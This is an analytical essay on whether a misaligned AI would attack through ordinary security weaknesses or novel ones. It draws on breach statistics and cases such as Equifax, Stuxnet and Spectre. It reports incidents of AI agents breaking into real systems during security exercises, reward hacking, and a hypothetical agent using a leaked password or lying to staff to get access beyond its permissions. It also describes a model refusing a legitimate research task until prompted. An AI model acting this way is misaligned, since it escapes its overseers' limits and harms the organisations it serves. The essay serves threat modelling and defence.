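# Would a capable misaligned AI use ordinary weaknesses or new kinds of attack?

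## What the question asks and how to grade how new an attack is

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Security teams can't guard every part of a computer system equally well, so they have to guess how such an AI would do harm and direct their money and attention accordingly. If it would behave much like a human intruder, patches, passwords and staff training deserve most of the budget. But a defence based on past break-ins could completely miss an AI that does things no human intruder has done.

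One case shows what is at stake. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of explaining why sales fell in the spring. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools: it chooses an action, runs it, reads the result and chooses again, so that it can take many steps towards a task without a person in between. This agent may read the sales database. It has no permission to read the customer database, which would make the job much easier. (A permission is a right that a system grants to an account, such as the right to read a file or run a program.)

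Besides doing the job with what it has, the agent has four options. It may come across a password that an engineer left in an old script. It may ask an employee for access and falsely claim that a manager has approved the request. It may find an unnoticed flaw in the database software. Or it may do something no defender has thought of, so nobody can give an example in advance.

The question is whether a capable misaligned AI would take an ordinary path or a novel one. A path is the sequence of steps by which a system gets from what it is allowed to do to a harmful result. An ordinary path uses only weaknesses that defenders already know about, while a novel path has at least one step that they had not anticipated.

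### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, applies the term to weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An exploit is the code, or the series of actions, that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

The engineer's password is an exposed credential, meaning a password, key or token left where outsiders can read it. The message to the employee is social engineering. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information that helps an attack. If an administrator had mistakenly opened the customer database to every account, the agent would not have needed to trick anyone. That mistake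 would be a misconfiguration, which NIST's *misconfiguration* entry describes as an incorrect or suboptimal set-up that may lead to vulnerabilities.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about when someone first exploits it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly count of zero-days by Google's threat analysts, uses a slightly wider definition that includes any flaw attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a flaw is already public and the maker has not fixed it.

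In AI development, a sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to circle, collecting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

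As reward hacking shows, a misaligned AI need not have a secret plan. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target system. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, but it called the behaviour misaligned because the models took harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. By the same standard, the sales agent would be misaligned if it used the engineer's password, even if its only aim was a good sales report.

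### The two answers

One answer is that a misaligned AI would do what human attackers do and use the easiest weakness that works. A new method takes effort to develop and may fail at the first attempt, whereas leaked passwords and unpatched servers are plentiful, and their use is well documented, including in the text AI models are trained on. GAO notes that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack, and that attackers tend to build their own only when a target's defences justify it. Standard tools also blend in with normal network activity, which would help an AI that had reason to avoid notice. Even a highly skilled attacker would have little reason to pass up an easy way in. This also fits how AI systems cheat on tests. According to OpenAI, most of these reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

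The opposing answer is that the record of human attacks mainly reflects human limits. Human attackers get tired, work in small teams, want to be paid and fear prison, so they stop at the first weakness that yields a profit. An AI system could run many copies at once, work on a problem for weeks, and search through combinations that would not justify a human team's wages. It may also have no interest in money, and so no reason to favor the targets that criminals choose. Defenders have based their lists of threats on what people have done, so as they block those threats, a larger share of the remaining ones will be threats not on the lists. OpenAI also provides evidence for this side. It describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are lacking, and it reports that reward hacks have become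 more complex as models have become more capable.

### Four grades of novelty

Both answers depend on what "new" means, and an attack can be new in quite different ways. A four-grade scale distinguishes these ways.

| Grade | What defenders already know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | The flaw or bad practice, and its remedy | At most, the knowledge that their own system has it |
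| New instance | The type of flaw | This particular flaw |
| New combination | The separate steps, some of which they may even permit | The idea that the steps join up into a path to harm |
| New kind | Nothing that covers the attack, because their model of the system treats the decisive step as impossible or harmless | The whole class of attack |

The break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how much an attacker can do with known weaknesses. GAO reconstructed it from company documents and interviews with officials. In March 2017 a US government team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a common framework for web applications. Two days later unknown people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Equifax had forwarded the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of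 date and the people responsible for the patch never got it. Equifax's own scan the following week also missed the flaw.

From 13 May, attackers used the hole to run commands. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to move from three databases to 48 more. Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. The attackers went unnoticed for about 76 days and reached the personal data of at least 145.5 million people, although every step of the attack had a standard remedy.

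Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic, was a new instance. One OpenSSL feature let a computer test whether a connection was alive by sending a short message, along with its stated length, and getting the same message back. The code did not check that length, so a sender could overstate it and also receive whatever lay next in the other computer's memory, which could include private encryption keys. OpenSSL's advisory, *SECADV 20140407* (2014), reported that up to 64 kilobytes of memory could be revealed this way.

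Heartbleed was a previously unknown flaw of a familiar type. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces it to a missing length check, which led the program to read past the end of a block of memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as "Out-of-bounds Read", a standing entry in the common catalogue of software weaknesses. Programmers had known for decades that they must check lengths.

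Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, was a new combination. It was built to sabotage an industrial plant, probably in Iran, by reprogramming the small computers that control machinery. Those controllers, and often the Windows machines that engineers used to program them, had no connection to the internet. According to a dossier by the security company Symantec, last revised in February 2011, the worm reached them through removable drives and local networks, using four flaws that Microsoft had not patched and another that was two years old. Its driver files were digitally signed with certificates stolen from two companies. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed their code and hid the change.

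Symantec analyst O'Murchu wrote in *An indepth look into Stuxnet* that each of these features was noteworthy on its own, and he drew attention to their combination in one threat. Hiding code on a controller had not been done before, but it looks more like an extension of a known class of attack than a new class, because rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's changes, were already familiar on Windows. Someone could still argue that this step alone deserves the highest grade.

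Spectre is the example of a new kind of attack. Researchers, not attackers, discovered it and reported it to the manufacturers. Kocher, Horn and colleagues made it public in January 2018 in *Spectre Attacks*. When a modern processor reaches a fork in a program and is still waiting on slow memory for the value that decides which way to go, it predicts the direction and runs ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor throws the work away and restores the program's earlier state, so engineers had assumed that wrong predictions were safe.

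They were not, because the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can train the processor to predict wrongly, so that it briefly processes a secret it should not have accessed. The attacker can then work out the secret by timing how fast different memory locations respond. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the vulnerability in every processor they tested that runs ahead in this way, including designs from Intel, AMD and ARM. The attack could work even on programs that had no errors. It broke an assumption behind many separate defences, including those that operating systems use to keep programs apart.

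The line between a new combination and a new kind of attack is not sharp. Kocher and colleagues describe Spectre as a combination of methods from earlier types of attack, and they say the vulnerability comes from how several common processor features work together. A useful test is to imagine a defender with a complete list of known weaknesses and unlimited time to try them in every order. That defender would have arrived at something like Stuxnet, but would not have arrived at Spectre without first giving up the belief that a processor reveals nothing about a computation it cancels. Researchers found a family of related attacks once they had given up that belief.

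### Why the grade matters

In arguments about AI, people who say "novel" often mean a zero-day, while people who deny that anything novel has happened often mean a new kind of attack. Both can be right about the same event. For example, if the sales agent found a missing length check in the database software, the flaw could be one that no human expert knew about and still be of a type found in textbooks.

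Counting every zero-day as a novel attack gives a much higher total than counting only attacks that experts had not seen before. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, examined the 58 zero-days that defenders detected and disclosed that year, then a record. Thirty-nine of them, or 67 per cent, were memory-corruption flaws, which have been a staple of software attacks for decades. Only two stood out to Stone as novel, and both were part of a single attack on iPhones. One relied on a classic arithmetic error, and what impressed her was the ingenuity of the exploit. The other was unusual because it escaped a sandbox through logic errors alone, without corrupting memory. At most two of the 58 therefore meet the stricter standard.

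Later years look similar. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days for 2022, of which 17 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 for 2025 and saw in them "known, yet prolific, problems", with memory-safety errors making up roughly 35 per cent. But they also mention that attackers, especially spyware vendors, had found novel techniques for getting past new security boundaries.

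These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public, a limit that Stone stresses. Defenders most easily find what they already know how to look for, so they are most likely to miss new kinds of attack. The figure of two in 58 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody can say by how much.

How new an attack is also affects what a defender can do. A patch closes a known weakness. No patch exists yet for a new instance of a known type, but a defender who knows the type can choose programming languages that prevent it, or limit how far an intruder gets after using it. Checking components one at a time does little good against a new combination, because each component may pass. Against a new kind of attack, a defender has only general measures, such as isolating the most valuable systems and watching for results that should not occur, whatever their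 cause.

### New to whom, and at which step

How new an attack is depends on what the particular defender knows. Two of Stuxnet's four unpatched flaws had surfaced before the worm used them. According to Symantec's timeline, unrelated malware used one of them in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of another in April 2009. Microsoft did not patch the second flaw until September 2010. eWeek's *Stuxnet Worm* says Microsoft didn't know about this flaw, although it had been mentioned publicly, so a reader of the magazine could have known about it before Microsoft did.

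The same thing happens on a larger scale when patches are slow to reach users. Google observed that patches could take so long to reach Android phones that a publicly known flaw was as useful to attackers as a zero-day. Knowledge can be uneven even within one organisation. At Equifax, the warning reached the company but not the people who needed it. It is fairest to judge an attack's novelty by what competent defenders of that sort of system could have known at the time. By that standard, the Equifax flaw was a known weakness, however surprised the administrators were.

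A path can also include steps of several grades. Stuxnet used a two-year-old flaw, stolen certificates and unpatched flaws before it reached the controllers. In the 2026 incidents, agents at OpenAI used exposed credentials and zero-days in the same intrusion. Labeling such a path by its most newsworthy step would be misleading. By the definition given earlier, a single unanticipated step makes the whole path novel, and the grade depends on the newest step or on how the steps fit together.

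That leaves open how much the new step contributed. An attacker may use a zero-day because defenders had closed every easier way in, so the attack needed something new. Or the attacker may have happened to find the zero-day before an exposed password that would have worked as well, in which case fixing the zero-day would have changed little. The ordinary steps also matter because, if the attacker cannot do without one of them, a defender who blocks it stops the whole attack, including the part nobody foresaw.

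## Starting from what human attackers do

People have been breaking into computer systems for decades, while the record of AI agents doing so is short. A forecast about misaligned AI can therefore start from what human attackers do, then correct for how an AI differs from them.

### How thieves robbed cash machines

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared the attacks that designers of cash machines had prepared for with the ones thieves used. In 1992 hundreds of customers were suing British banks and building societies, and the customers' side hired Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

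The designers had worried mainly about secret codes, and assumed that criminals would have the expertise of a government signals agency. In the usual system, the bank derived each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key, so anyone who got the key could forge a card for any account.

Anderson attributed most of the frauds to "implementation errors and management failures", not to code-breaking or other technical attacks. Two men convicted at Winchester had stood in cash machine queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up the tickets those people threw away. The bank printed the full account number on each ticket, so the men could copy it onto a blank card. A bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Another bank dropped its rule that two people must jointly control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose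 tenfold.

The attacks thieves did not use are just as revealing. A study at a Canadian bank had estimated that finding one of the keys that protect traffic between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. With that key, a thief could read every PIN the bank sent or received over the network. Anderson thought organised crime could easily afford this, but he reported no case of anyone doing it. Only two of the technical weaknesses he described in banks' encryption products had led to losses, and he thought both could just as well count as implementation failures.

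Anderson's survey can't give exact proportions, because he was working for one side in a lawsuit and British banks kept no central record of complaints. But a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency (NSA) supported his findings. After hearing some of the results at a Cambridge workshop in April 1993, the scientist said that the vast majority of security failures occur at the level of implementation detail.

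However, human attacks may look ordinary partly because people are slow to notice what is possible. In one of Anderson's cases, a large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account, so a thief could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. Criminals took fifteen years to work this out, although it needed little equipment once someone had thought of it.

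### What the NSA's chief hacker said

Bank thieves may have lacked the skill for more sophisticated attacks, but the NSA has it. Rob Joyce was head of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, when he spoke at the USENIX Enigma security conference in January 2016. His talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), discussed which defences most frustrate intruders.

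Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, quotes Joyce as saying that state use of zero-days is "not that common", because there are "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky, and more productive". Motherboard reports that, in the same talk, he dismissed the idea that states run on an "engine of zero-days". The press accounts differ slightly in wording but agree on his meaning.

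People sometimes overstate Joyce's claim. As Schneier quotes him, he said only that persistence and focus would be enough for big corporate networks, and he gave no figure. He also had a reason to play down zero-days, since critics wanted the NSA to report the flaws it found so that makers could fix them. Schneier was one of those critics, as the title of his piece suggests. Still, an agency can hoard zero-days and seldom use them, if it saves them for targets it can't get into any other way.

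### How break-ins began in 2025

Two yearly reports give more recent figures. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and counts a case as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, bases *M-Trends 2026* on break-ins it investigated during 2025, so the report over-represents victims who call in specialists.

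Both reports record how the attacker first got in. Verizon's percentages exclude breaches caused by staff error or by insiders misusing their access, and Mandiant's exclude cases where investigators could not identify the first step.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deception of people | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting | 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing |

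The columns do not add up to 100 because the table leaves out some ways of getting in. For example, in 10 per cent of Mandiant's cases the attackers used access that a different group had already gained. Pretexting means inventing a situation to talk the victim into helping, often by phone, and it overlaps heavily with what Mandiant calls voice phishing. Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials typically includes cases where the earliest trace is an intruder logging in with a valid password, however the intruder got it.

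In Verizon's data, exploitation of software flaws rose from 20 per cent in the previous edition to 31 per cent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that stolen credentials lost the top spot for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Their share fell from 22 to 13 per cent, but it would have been 16 per cent if Verizon had not started counting pretexting separately. Exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years, though in the Asia-Pacific region their share fell from 64 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025.

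Stolen credentials still matter. They played a part at some stage in 39 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied, more than exploited flaws did. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw often still needs somebody's password to go further.

Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are old, so more exploitation does not necessarily mean more novelty. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Verizon had data on attacks against 991 of them over the past year. Attackers went after nearly half of these almost every day, and 80 per cent of that group had entered the public register of flaws before 2024. This figure counts flaws rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show what share of victims were breached through an old flaw. But many old flaws remain open. In 2025 organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws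 found on their systems, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

Mandiant's evidence fits less well with the view that a misaligned AI would use ordinary weaknesses. The three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, gives the average time to exploitation as minus seven days, meaning attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch existed.

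The two sets of figures are compatible because the same flaw can be exploited first while it is still new and again by other attackers once it is known. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch, and six more used it afterwards. The SAP, Oracle and Microsoft flaws were also new instances of familiar types. The SAP and Oracle software failed to check who was making a request and what they were allowed to do, and Microsoft's software trusted data it should not have.

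Attackers who use AI tools also seem to have kept to familiar techniques. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group asked for help with 15 attack techniques. A typical technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the techniques appeared in one program or none. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study sorted every request into a standard catalogue of techniques, so it could not have identified a wholly new kind of attack as new.

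These figures allow a crude starting estimate. Suppose that a third of break-ins begin with a software flaw and, to err on the side of novelty, that all of those flaws are zero-days. In Stone's review of 2021, two of 58 zero-days stood out as novel. A human attacker might then get in through a new instance of a known type of flaw up to a third of the time, but through something more novel only about 1 per cent of the time (a third of 2/58).

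The second number is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The calculation mixes different years, treats every flaw as leading to the same number of break-ins, and leaves out undetected attacks and everything the attacker does after getting in.

### Why the cheapest sufficient route wins

An attacker needs only one open route, so a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company has 200 places where a known weakness could appear, such as an unpatched server or an account with too many permissions, and it keeps each one closed 99 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 200 are closed at a given moment is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Even this very careful company would have at least one open about 87 per cent of the time. Not every opening would help the attacker, but the attacker can try several.

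Joyce made the same point from the attacker's side. According to IBTimes UK, he warned companies not to dismiss three obscure failures in a security test just because 97 other checks had passed, since a state attacker will go after those three. He said his teams would "look and look and look" for such a gap.

An attacker with several routes open can compare how long each is likely to take. If each attempt takes *c* hours and works with probability *p*, the attacker can expect to spend *c*/*p* hours before succeeding. To use invented numbers, trying a leaked password might take an hour and work one time in ten, for an expected ten hours. Developing a new exploit might take a thousand hours and work half the time, for an expected two thousand. A fuller calculation would include the consequences of getting caught. The new exploit is the better choice only if it reaches something that the password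 can't. For the sales agent described earlier, the engineer's password opens the customer database just as well as a new exploit would.

Known routes are also more dependable. They have worked on other victims, so the attacker knows roughly how they fail, whereas a new method may get its first real test on the target. An attacker also has good reason to save a new method, because once the victim or the software's maker spots it, they can fix the flaw for everyone.

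If this account is right, attackers should change routes when the easiest one changes, and Mandiant's figures suggest that they do. Email phishing started 22 per cent of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2022 but only 6 per cent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. Mandiant notes that a live conversation gets past automated controls much more easily than an email does. The route also depends on the target. In break-ins to cloud services, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23 per cent, and software flaws accounted for only 6 per cent. In both cases, attackers who found one ordinary route harder mostly turned to another.

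This argument gives reason to expect an ordinary attack only while at least one ordinary route is open, is good enough for the attacker's purpose and takes less effort than the new alternatives. Stuxnet's makers targeted controllers with no internet connection, and they built something new. An attacker who could easily invent new kinds of attack might use them even while ordinary routes were still open.

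Most of the attackers in these statistics had to get in from outside, while an AI agent at work in a company already has an account and some permissions. Its closest human counterpart is the bank clerk with the extra card. The ordinary routes open to an agent are mostly passwords and excess permissions, which companies are slow to fix. Verizon found that companies' suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud systems.

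### What state attackers show, and where the comparison breaks down

Criminals want a profit, and that alone could explain why they stop at the first weakness that makes them money. State espionage teams are a better comparison for an AI, because they have money, can wait and are not trying to make a profit. State-linked attackers were behind close to 15 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied, usually for espionage.

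Espionage groups also favour ordinary methods. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all its cases. Groups that want to stay that long use little custom malware and rely on tools already present in the victim's systems. Together with Joyce's account, this is the best evidence that a misaligned AI would use ordinary weaknesses. If patience and money were enough to produce novel attacks, these groups should be producing them routinely, but they apparently aren't doing so against ordinary companies.

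Some human attackers do come close to combining known techniques in a new way. One group that Mandiant links to China hid on network devices that cannot run the usual monitoring software, then logged in to other systems with valid credentials. It copied virtual machines, which are whole computers simulated in software, and searched the switched-off copies for passwords, which avoided setting off alarms on the originals. No single step is exotic, but together they got round a defence built on the assumption that an intruder would have to touch a running machine. Statistics on how attackers first get in don't capture this kind of ingenuity.

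State teams also work under limits, only some of which an AI would share. They have few people who can discover a new type of attack, so it makes sense to save those people for targets that resist everything else. An AI with the same skill would not be scarce in that way, because its operators, or the AI itself if it had the access, could run as many copies as the available computing power allowed. This difference weakens the comparison between state teams and an AI more than any other.

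States also favour familiar methods because they fear exposure. A distinctive new technique can reveal who used it, and its discovery may ruin other operations that depend on it. An AI that was trying to avoid detection would have a similar reason to use familiar methods. But the Claude models in the break-ins that Anthropic assessed showed no sign of hiding. A system that isn't trying to hide doesn't need ordinary methods for stealth, though it may still prefer them because they take less effort.

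State hackers answer to superiors, who want results by a certain date and probably approve proven methods more readily than experiments. An AI agent often has limited time or computing power, which also favours whatever works quickly. But no superior reviews its choice of method unless someone has built in such a check, so a misaligned agent may try things that a cautious official would have rejected.

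The last limit concerns the targets. Most companies are not well defended, so even a superb team seldom needs its best work to get into one. An AI attacking the same companies would find the same weaknesses, so the human record carries over fairly well for those targets. An AI trying to get out of a sandbox may find no such weaknesses, and its developers may be watching for attempts. The nearest human cases are attacks on hardened targets, and Stuxnet shows that people do invent new attacks when they face one. The chance of a novel path should therefore be higher than one in a hundred for an AI in a well-built sandbox, but there are too few human cases to say how much higher.

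## Adjusting for patience, parallel copies and breadth of search

Most arguments that a misaligned AI would use new kinds of attack start from the premise that it would not be limited, as state agencies are, by the small number of people who can invent them. Bruce Schneier, the NSA critic mentioned earlier, made an early version of this argument in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), where he predicted that AI systems would find hacks that people miss in software, tax codes and financial rules.

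An AI can keep working on one problem, run as thousands of copies, and draw on every technical field at once. Each of these abilities could make new kinds of attack easier to find, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check how much each one helps.

### Working on one problem for longer

A human researcher who has found nothing after a month has to decide whether a second month is worth the salary and the boredom. Some flaws probably survive because nobody thought the longer search was worthwhile. An AI agent's hundredth hour of work costs about as much as its first, so whoever pays for it can afford searches that no employer would pay a person to finish.

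Whether extra hours produce anything depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for flaws in twelve core components of Windows. The models had no source code or hints about where to look, and each could write up to three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per component. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, 43 of them in the last third of its budget, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 in the first third, six in the second and one in the last, although it continued to file reports. More time would probably have helped Sol a good deal but Grok hardly at all.

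Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a long search on a harder problem. One of the company's researchers and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages.

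In a companion project, the same model needed some human prompting to persist. Anthropic asked it to improve the best attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. At first the model would not try, on the grounds that nobody could do better against such a well-studied cipher. After some prompting it began, but it kept looking for simple attacks and at one point proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher had to repeat that the aim was a hard, new result. Three days after the last of these messages, the model had the idea that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

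This is one anecdote about mathematical research, and giving up on a hard problem isn't quite the same as picking an easy way to break a rule. Still, the model was able to carry out a long search for something new, and it drifted towards easier work when left to itself.

Patience also weakens some defences more than others. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that defences that only make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. Hard barriers hold up better. In Anthropic's tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working break-in, even after several thousand scans. It did write several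 working exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine and wanted full control. An AI agent working inside a company often starts with such an account.

### Running thousands of copies

Suppose one attempt finds a usable new flaw with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

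1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, one attempt is hardly worth making. The chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent with a thousand attempts and about 95 per cent with three thousand, and ten thousand attempts almost always produce one. A human team could not make a thousand separate attempts at one target, but a company with an AI model can pay to run that many.

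Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the cost of finding the flaw is closer to the full $20,000, although that total also covered several dozen other findings.

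One success in a thousand runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so this result does not establish that *p* = 1/1,000. The runs were also not repeats of the same attempt, because the researchers told each agent to concentrate on a different file.

They did that because of a weakness in the formula, which holds only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and much the same habits, so they tend to notice the same things and overlook the same things. Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of overlap. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), then *n* attempts are worth roughly

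*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, apply this to repeated attempts by language models and call it crude. Even so, it shows how much a small correlation matters. The table assumes ten thousand attempts, each with a one in a thousand chance of success.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
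| 0 | 10,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

If the correlation between copies' attempts is ρ, any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.01, even a million copies are equivalent to no more than a hundred independent attempts.

An invented example makes the reason clearer. Suppose half of all software products contain a flaw the model can recognise, and each run on one of those products has a 1 in 500 chance of finding it. The other half contain only flaws the model cannot recognise. Averaged over all products, a run still succeeds one time in a thousand, and the correlation between runs is about 0.001. At least one of ten thousand runs will almost certainly succeed on a product from the first half, but all of them will fail on a product from the second. The overall chance of success is therefore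 50 per cent, somewhat lower than the estimate from the table's rule of thumb, and running more copies of the same model will not raise it.

How large is the overlap in practice? Measurements exist for related tasks, and they vary a lot. When models grade answers, repetition adds very little: *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) puts the value of ten ratings by the same model at between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Searching for flaws leaves more room for luck. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical AI scans of Pillow, a library for handling images. Each scan flagged between 125 and 147 suspicious places in the code, and together they flagged 243. Three scans were enough to recover 76 per cent of that total on average. If every scan had caught each place with the same independent chance, three would have recovered about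 90 per cent. The scans do overlap, then, but far less than the ratings do. (Some of the flagged places may not be real flaws.)

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small models could rediscover 95 real flaws. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and AISLE's own system had found the flaws. Each model received the right files and went over them four times. The repeated passes agreed with one another more than independent attempts would have. The best model found 65 of the flaws in its four passes, while one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, even though three of those four were weaker than the best model. In the runs where models first wrote themselves a briefing on the code, every model missed the same 11 flaws in every pass.

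Mixing models therefore helps at least a little, and the Windows test suggests it may help more when the models differ greatly in ability. Kim and colleagues looked at 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had read the same piece of code by the same point in its budget and never reported a valid flaw there.

The overlap is large enough to annoy the people who receive the reports. In April, Greg KH wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw to him and other Linux kernel maintainers within the few days it takes to fix one. Others in the discussion blamed AI tools. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that researchers with similar tools kept finding the same flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security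 Workflow* (2026).

If copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, a defender who runs that model first can fix many of the flaws that an attacker's copies would have found later. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a better model.

An attacker can also make the copies less alike. OpenAI did this on a very large scale in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents proved that, according to the equations of fluid flow, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. This settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Around 10,000 agents worked at the same time, and the proof was ready about 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them had run throughout, they would have worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or a century, but the true figure is lower because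 OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

OpenAI told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work used a little over two-fifths of those tokens, so its share would be about $6.5 million.

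OpenAI varied the ten thousand tries by asking some groups of agents to prove that the speed stays finite and others to prove that it doesn't, and by encouraging the groups to try different approaches. Agents within a group exchanged messages, and OpenAI passed useful ideas between groups. The formula doesn't describe a search like this, because later attempts build on earlier ones. Cooperation can make the copies more alike, because bad ideas spread as easily as good ones, but it can also let one copy use an idea that another has dropped. In the attack on HAWK, one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second worked out how to use it, and after some discussion they agreed that the attack worked.

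### Drawing on every field at once

An attack that combines two specialities usually requires a person who knows both, or two specialists who happen to talk to each other. Among 100 technical specialities there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no security team employs people to cover more than a few of these. A model trained on the literature of all 100 has the breadth to examine any pair in a single run. Most pairs will yield no attack, but patience and parallel copies make it practical to work through them.

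HAWK is partly an example of this. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK relies on. The model supplied that knowledge after an extensive review of the published work. Other researchers had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but nobody had established whether HAWK's lattice contained one that could be found efficiently until the model found one.

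In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the attack invents no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools. He found this worrying because public-key cryptography rests on a handful of hard mathematical problems, and he thinks too few people have examined them to be sure that no better attacks remain.

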